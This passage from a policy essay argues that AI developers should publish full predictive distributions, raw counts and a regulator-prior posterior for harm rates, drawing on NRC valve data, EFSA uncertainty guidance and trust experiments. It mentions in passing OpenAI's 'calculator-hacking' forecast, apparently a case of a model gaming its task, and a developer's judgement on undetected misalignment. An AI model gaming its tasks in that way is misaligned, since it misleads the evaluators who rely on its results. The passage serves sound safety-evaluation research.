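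Adding an interval helps, but its bound applies to only one probability level, and tests with the same bound can differ in how likely the harm rate is to exceed other limits. A test with no harmful outputs in 1,000 and a test with 10 in 5,650 both have a 95% upper bound of 0.30%. The probability that the harm rate exceeds 0.1% is 37% after the first test and 97% after the second. The probability that it exceeds 0.5% is higher after the first test, at 0.7% compared with less than 0.01%.

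A reader with the whole distribution can answer all of these questions. In simple cases, publishing it takes only two numbers, such as the parameters 2 and 10,000 of model B's beta posterior. The raw counts are equally useful in such cases, because readers can combine them with any prior. The distribution is more useful than the counts when the developer has corrected for repeated prompts, grader errors or past forecast errors, since outsiders can't reproduce those corrections from the counts alone.

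### Two regulators that state their uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published distributions for rare equipment failures since 2007. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, contains the latest full set. For most of the ways a component can fail, it lists the number of failures, the number of demands (occasions when the component had to work) or hours, the parameters of a beta or gamma distribution, and that distribution's mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles.

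One entry is a zero-numerator problem. Turbine bypass valves, which route steam around a plant's turbine, never failed to close in 2,367 demands. Ma and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior and published a Beta(0.5, 2,370) distribution for the failure rate, with a mean of 2.1 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 8.1 in 10,000. Anyone can use those two parameters to calculate figures that the table leaves out, such as the roughly 3% probability that the failure rate exceeds 1 in 1,000.

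The NRC feeds these distributions into its risk models of individual plants. Its staff use the models daily, including to check the risk analyses that plant owners submit when they want to change their licences. A table of upper bounds would work badly in these models, because adding up many bounds exaggerates the total risk.

The entry for air-operated valves shows why counts are sometimes not enough. These valves failed to close 27 times in 165,942 demands. Applying the Jeffreys prior to those totals alone would give a 95th percentile of about 2.2 in 10,000. The published figure is 6.6 in 10,000, three times as high, because the analysis allows for differences between plants. Outsiders can use the wider distribution but can't rebuild it, because only members of an industry body can access the underlying database.

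Publication hasn't made the NRC's choices neutral. An earlier edition used a deliberately wide distribution for some components, so that a plant's own data could easily override it. Ma and colleagues explain that the NRC's analysts dropped it because it led to "excessive uncertainty" in the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core. That is a practical reason to narrow a distribution, not evidence that the narrower one is right. In response to industry comments, the 2020 update also used only the most recent 15 years of data, according to the NRC's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*. Performance has improved since the 1980s, so leaving out older years would tend to lower the estimates. Because the NRC publishes both old and new figures, critics can at least see the effect of such changes.

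The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, has a broader rule that covers judgements as well as counts. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires all of EFSA's own assessments to identify the sources of uncertainty and describe their combined effect on the conclusion. It recommends expressing as much of this as possible in numbers.

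EFSA lets its assessors give a probability bound, such as "less than a 10% chance that the value exceeds 5", instead of a full distribution. They can combine such bounds without knowing whether or how the uncertainties are related. Suppose a developer judges that there is less than a 10% chance that skilled attacks make up more than 1 in 100,000 uses, and less than a 5% chance that more than 20% of them succeed. The chance that such attacks cause more than 2 harmful outputs per million uses is then below 15%.

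In both precedents, a public body publishes the uncertainty, rather than the company whose product is in question. Nuclear plant owners supply failure data, and a national laboratory estimates the distributions for the regulator. EFSA's rule binds its own scientists. These cases therefore show that a public body can publish distributions for rare events over many years, but they are weaker evidence that companies would honestly publish their own. The nuclear estimates also cover equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI developer may replace its model after a few months, long before it has 15 years of data.

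### How readers respond

A common worry is that admitting uncertainty makes people trust the figures less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the estimate alone and the range was not statistically significant.

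The next three experiments varied the width of the range, the wording and the topic. The fourth, which the researchers preregistered, used a national UK sample and figures on migration, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four experiments and found that a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. An explicit verbal statement reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03), while the verbal statement reduced it by 0.21.

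They also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers of that version noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians no less. The participants had volunteered and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a sceptical audience.

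*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number at most slightly and did not affect trust in its source.

This evidence counts against describing uncertainty only in words, as developers mostly do for catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence on whether readers would understand a distribution. In the second of the UK experiments, people noticed that there was a range, but doubling or halving it made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. This matters because width is the main difference between models A and B. None of the UK experiments showed people a full distribution, a rate near zero or a company's claim about its own product.

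A developer could deal with this by publishing two versions. The public summary would give a count and a range for a familiar number of uses, such as "between 23 and 560 incidents in a million uses". The full distribution would go in a data file for regulators, researchers and journalists. EFSA makes a similar division, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) has separate advice for people who explain the agency's assessments to others. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* reports that officials at a 2021 workshop stressed how useful they found accessible information on uncertainty, although this is the agency's own account of a training event.

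### Developers could choose a favourable prior

A developer could make model B look far safer without running another test by starting from a Beta(1, 99,999) prior, as though it had already seen about 100,000 harmless outputs. The probability of a harm rate above 2 in 10,000 would then fall from 41% to less than 1 in 100 million. The published posterior would be Beta(2, 109,998), which looks like the result of a very large test.

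If the developer also publishes its counts, here 1 harmful and 9,999 harmless outputs, readers can subtract them from the posterior's two parameters to recover the prior and replace it with another. Without the counts, readers cannot tell how much of the distribution came from the test.

The NRC has dealt with a dispute of this kind. A group of plant owners proposed its own priors for FLEX equipment, the portable pumps and generators that plants keep for emergencies. In a review for the NRC, specialists from Idaho National Laboratory reran the analysis with several alternative priors, including one whose mean was ten times the industry-wide value. The Jeffreys prior, combined with data from the portable equipment alone, gave the most conservative results in every case. The reviewers could make this comparison only because they had the data and the proposed priors.

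A regulator could go further and set a reference prior that every developer has to use. The prior would still affect the predictions, most of all when a test finds no harmful outputs, but the regulator would choose it before seeing anyone's results. Each developer could also present and defend its own prior, much as the FDA's draft guidance asks drug companies to do.

Leaving this to good practice probably won't be enough. Academic researchers often omit basic details of their Bayesian analyses, and AI companies have more reason than they do to leave out an awkward comparison. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses, in which more than half did not report the settings of their priors and 88% did not check how much the prior affected the results. In a review of 70 epidemiology articles, 33 did not specify the prior and 66 reported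 no such check.

### A precise curve can come from the wrong sample

The distribution for model A is narrow because the developer ran 100,000 tests. If those tests don't resemble real use, the narrow distribution gives readers false confidence. An interval based only on sampling error would have done the same for OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast.

Benford and colleagues warn that analysing one dataset with one statistical model measures only part of the uncertainty. EFSA's assessors must then account for the rest, by expert judgement if necessary. For models A and B, we can base this adjustment on OpenAI's past forecast errors on disallowed content, typically a factor of about 1.9. If tests of both models predict real use no better than that, the probability of a harm rate above 2 in 10,000 rises from 1% to about 19% for model A. For model B it barely changes, from 41% to 42%, because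 the small test already left so much uncertainty.

This objection applies at least as strongly to the alternatives. An upper bound or a plain count from an unrepresentative sample is just as misleading, and neither offers an obvious way to show the extra uncertainty. A developer that publishes a distribution can widen it to include that uncertainty and show both curves. But a rule that required only the distribution of sampling error would reward developers for running huge numbers of cheap, unrealistic tests. So the rule should also require developers to allow for the difference between tests and actual use, based on past forecasts where they exist.

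Some uncertainties will be impossible to quantify, such as whether someone will publish a new kind of attack. Under a useful rule from Benford and colleagues, assessors must say where such an uncertainty arises, why they couldn't quantify it and what they assumed about it, but must not call it "minor" or "unlikely". An assessor who can defend such a word knows something about the size of the uncertainty and should include that knowledge in the numbers.

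### An upper bound may be enough for a pass-or-fail rule

Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is at most 2 in 10,000. Model A passes with a bound of 1.7 in 10,000, and model B fails with 4.7. The regulator can apply this rule without seeing the rest of either distribution, and could even use a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which needs no prior.

The objection is right about the decision, but others will use the same test for different purposes. A hospital that plans to use model B 50,000 times might want the probability of at least one incident, and an insurer might want the expected number of incidents in a year. Neither can calculate this from the bound alone. The regulator may also change its limit later.

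Kruschke separates the posterior from decisions based on it, because those decisions also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If researchers report the full posterior, readers can apply their own decision rules. A regulator can therefore keep a simple bound as its pass-or-fail test and still require developers to publish the full distribution.

EFSA also lets assessors state a conclusion without a probability if scientists and decision-makers have agreed in advance what level of probability counts as certain. If the evidence falls short of that level, the assessors must report that they cannot reach a conclusion. AI safety reports could use a word such as "safe" in the same way, once a regulator had set the probability it requires.

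### Some harms have no usable data

Requiring developers to publish a predictive distribution for an AI-caused catastrophe that has never happened would probably make safety reports worse. The distribution would be little more than the developer's prior. Readers could hardly test it against later events, and its smooth curve would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

Developers can still be clearer. Benford and colleagues argue that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if there is some relevant evidence, and that an approximate range is acceptable. EFSA attaches fixed probability ranges to its verbal labels. "Unlikely" means 10–33%, "very unlikely" 5–10%, "extremely unlikely" 1–5% and "almost impossible" at most 1%. If Anthropic had used this scale when it called severe, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", readers would have known it meant a 5–10% chance.

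EFSA's labels would need finer steps for catastrophic risks, because chances of 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion are both labelled "almost impossible". A developer that can't defend any range should say so. On EFSA's scale, that is a range of 0–100%, which assessors report as "inconclusive" or "unknown". A developer that can defend only a few beliefs could use conservative Bayesian inference to publish the worst result consistent with them instead of a full distribution.

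### Four reporting rules compared

The choice between reporting rules depends largely on what an outsider can recompute from the published figures. The table uses model B.

| Rule | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can recompute | What the outsider still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only | 1 harmful output in 10,000 tests | Any bound, posterior or forecast, if the tests were independent and the labels correct | Reproduce corrections for clusters, graders or past errors |
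| Upper bound | 4.7 in 10,000 at 95% | Whether the model meets that limit or a looser one at the same level | Find the expected number of incidents or the probability of exceeding another limit |
| Full distribution | Beta(2, 10,000) | The probability of any harm rate, and a forecast for any number of uses | Separate the developer's prior from its data |
| Full distribution, raw counts and a regulator's prior | All of the above, plus a second posterior | The effect of the developer's prior, results under other priors, and comparisons between developers | Check how the developer chose the tests or labelled the outputs |

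Counts take the least work to publish and are more useful than a bound alone. If testers try each prompt several times, the developer should publish the results for each prompt, because the total doesn't show whether the harmful outputs are clustered in a few prompts. A full distribution without counts is the easiest to manipulate, through the choice of prior, even though it looks the most sophisticated.

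For harms common enough to count in tests, or nearly so, the best rule is to require developers to publish the full predictive distribution, the counts, and a second posterior computed from a regulator's prior. This adds little work, since a developer that has run the tests already has the counts, and the second posterior takes little time to compute. A regulator with enough expertise could calculate the distributions from the counts itself, as the NRC's contractors do for valves and pumps, which would also help developers without statisticians.

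The main reason to require developers to publish full predictive distributions is that outsiders could then check their forecasts. The nuclear and food-safety precedents show that regulators can make such reporting routine, but not that it led to better decisions. A regulator could start by requiring the largest developers to publish forecasts for a few well-defined harms, compare those forecasts with what happened, and then decide whether to extend the rule.

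### A model report

Developers could use Kruschke's guidelines, which the glioma researchers followed. The guidelines have six steps: explain the model and its prior, report how the computation ran, describe the posterior, state any decision and its criteria, show how the results change under other priors, and make the analysis reproducible.

Kruschke assumes that researchers report all the relevant data honestly and does not try to cover study design, so a safety report also has to state the population of uses, the sampling plan, the stopping rule and the grader's error rates. It should also list every other test of the same harm, because a developer could run five tests and publish only the one with the fewest harmful outputs.

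The table shows how such a report might look. All of its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Goal | Forecast how many replies in the next million uses will recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine |
| Population | English-language consumer chats; agents and business customers excluded |
| Test | One new reply to each of 50,000 past conversations, drawn at random; size fixed in advance; no other tests of this harm |
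| Labels | A grader model flagged 60 replies, and doctors confirmed 4 as harmful. The grader had caught 180 of 200 known harmful replies |
| Statistical model | Independent replies with a common harm rate; a 90% chance of detecting each harmful reply |
| Developer's prior | Beta(2, 19,998), from the previous model's 20 harmful replies in 200,000, each counted as a tenth of a new one |
| Prior predictive check | The prior gave a 95% range of 0 to 14 confirmed cases in the test |
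| Computation | Numerical integration on a fine grid, so no sampling diagnostics needed |
| Posterior for the harm rate | Median 0.87 in 10,000; 95% credible interval 0.34 to 1.8, with 2.5% in each tail |
| Predictive interval, sampling error only | 33 to 180 incidents in a million uses (95%) |
| Predictive interval, past forecast errors included | 17 to 390 incidents in a million uses (95%) |
| Not quantified | Changes in how people use the model after release; the forecast assumes none |
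| Decision rule | Release if the chance of more than 350 incidents in a million uses is at most 5% |
| Result with the developer's prior | 3%, so the model passes |
| Result with the regulator's uniform prior | 6%, so the model fails |
| Files | Code, labels for every reply, the full predictive distribution, and dummy conversations in place of private ones |

The entry for the posterior specifies 2.5% in each tail because another common credible interval contains the most probable values. The two intervals are similar for a symmetrical curve but can differ noticeably for a skewed one. For example, with a uniform prior and no harmful outputs in the test, only the interval of most probable values includes a harm rate of zero.

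Using dummy conversations follows Kruschke's advice for data that researchers can't release. The dummy conversations let outsiders check that the code runs, and the real labels let them repeat the calculation. Outsiders still couldn't judge whether the doctors labelled the replies correctly, so a regulator or an independent auditor would need access to a sample of the original conversations.

In this invented case, the decision depends on the prior. Kruschke asks researchers to report such reversals, and a developer that published only its own result would hide this one. The regulator would have to say before the test which prior it will use, or what it will do if the two priors lead to different decisions. It could, for example, require more tests.
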